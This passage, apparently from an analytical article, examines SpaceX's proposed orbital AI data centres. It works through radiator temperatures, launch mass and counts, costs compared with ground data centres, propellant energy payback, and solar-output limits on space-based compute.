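According to Szondy, each satellite has 110 square metres of double-sided radiator. By the radiation formula, the radiator would have to run at about 80°C to shed the average load and 113°C to shed the peak, which is hotter than processors normally run. SpaceX may intend the peaks to be short, or may enlarge the radiators. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) describes a 150-kilowatt version, for which a radiator of the same area would have to run at only 67°C.

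SpaceX has not yet shown that it can launch this much. The table uses Starlink's mass per kilowatt and 200 tonnes per Starship flight.

| Computing in orbit | Mass (tonnes) | Launches | Launches a year to replace satellites every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 20,500 | about 100 | 20 |
| 175 gigawatts (Starmind) | 3.6 million | 18,000 | 3,600 |
| 1 terawatt | 20.5 million | 100,000 | 20,000 |

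SpaceX is seeking permission for up to 456 launches a year from its Texas site, according to PJ Media's *Waste Not, Want Not* (2026). Mediasat reports that Starship put just 26 Starlink satellites into orbit on each of its test flights of 28 September and 13 November. SpaceWar notes that optimistic valuations of SpaceX assume it will begin deploying 100 gigawatts a year in 2028, which would take about 28 launches a day. SpaceX's chips would come largely from Terafab, which is still under construction.

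An enthusiast quoted by PJ Media puts the cost of launching a gigawatt of satellites at $1.3 billion, a small amount next to the $30–50 billion for the chips. That estimate assumes a launch price of $100 per kilogram and satellites about a third lighter per kilowatt than Starlinks. At Starlink's mass per kilowatt and today's launch price, the launch would cost $74 billion, twice the price of a gigawatt of servers and their data centre on the ground.

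Electricity is a modest part of the cost of AI computing, so even free launches would bring limited savings. Supplying a gigawatt for five years costs $3–15 billion at the prices quoted by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. Orbit also avoids paying for land and grid connections, but technicians cannot replace failed chips there, so operators must launch spares. SpaceX warned investors in a risk disclosure, covered by The Next Web, that the plan might not become commercially viable. Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to reject the application, partly because of the risk of collisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). Amazon and Viasat compete with SpaceX in the satellite business.

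### What still limits compute in space

Launching satellites takes energy as well as money. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put propellant at about $8 per kilogram of payload. At their prices, and with Starship's mix of methane and oxygen, that buys about 5.6 kilograms of methane, which holds 280 megajoules. A satellite weighing 20.5 kilograms per kilowatt would need 67 days to deliver as much energy as the methane used to launch it held. Even if launch were the only thing that took energy, an orbital power system could not double in less than about 46 days, compared with 16 days for Binder's design on the ground. A 46-day doubling time is still much shorter than any forecast for fabs.

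Radiators would make up much of the mass. At an illustrative 5 kilograms per square metre, a terawatt would need about 4 million tonnes of them. A petawatt would take 100 million launches, a thousand times the table's figure for a terawatt, so builders would need materials from beyond Earth. A lunar industry like the one Metzger and colleagues modelled could supply metal and solar cells. According to its *S-1/A* (2026), a document for investors, SpaceX intends to build an electromagnetic launcher on the Moon that would throw payloads into space without rockets.

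The final limit in the solar system is the Sun's output of 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts. If panels turned 20% of it into electricity, power could double about 34 times from 6 PW. At Starlink's mass per kilowatt, the satellites producing this power would weigh 1.6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, about a quarter of Earth's mass. To use all the sunlight, builders would have to make the satellites far lighter or take apart a planet.
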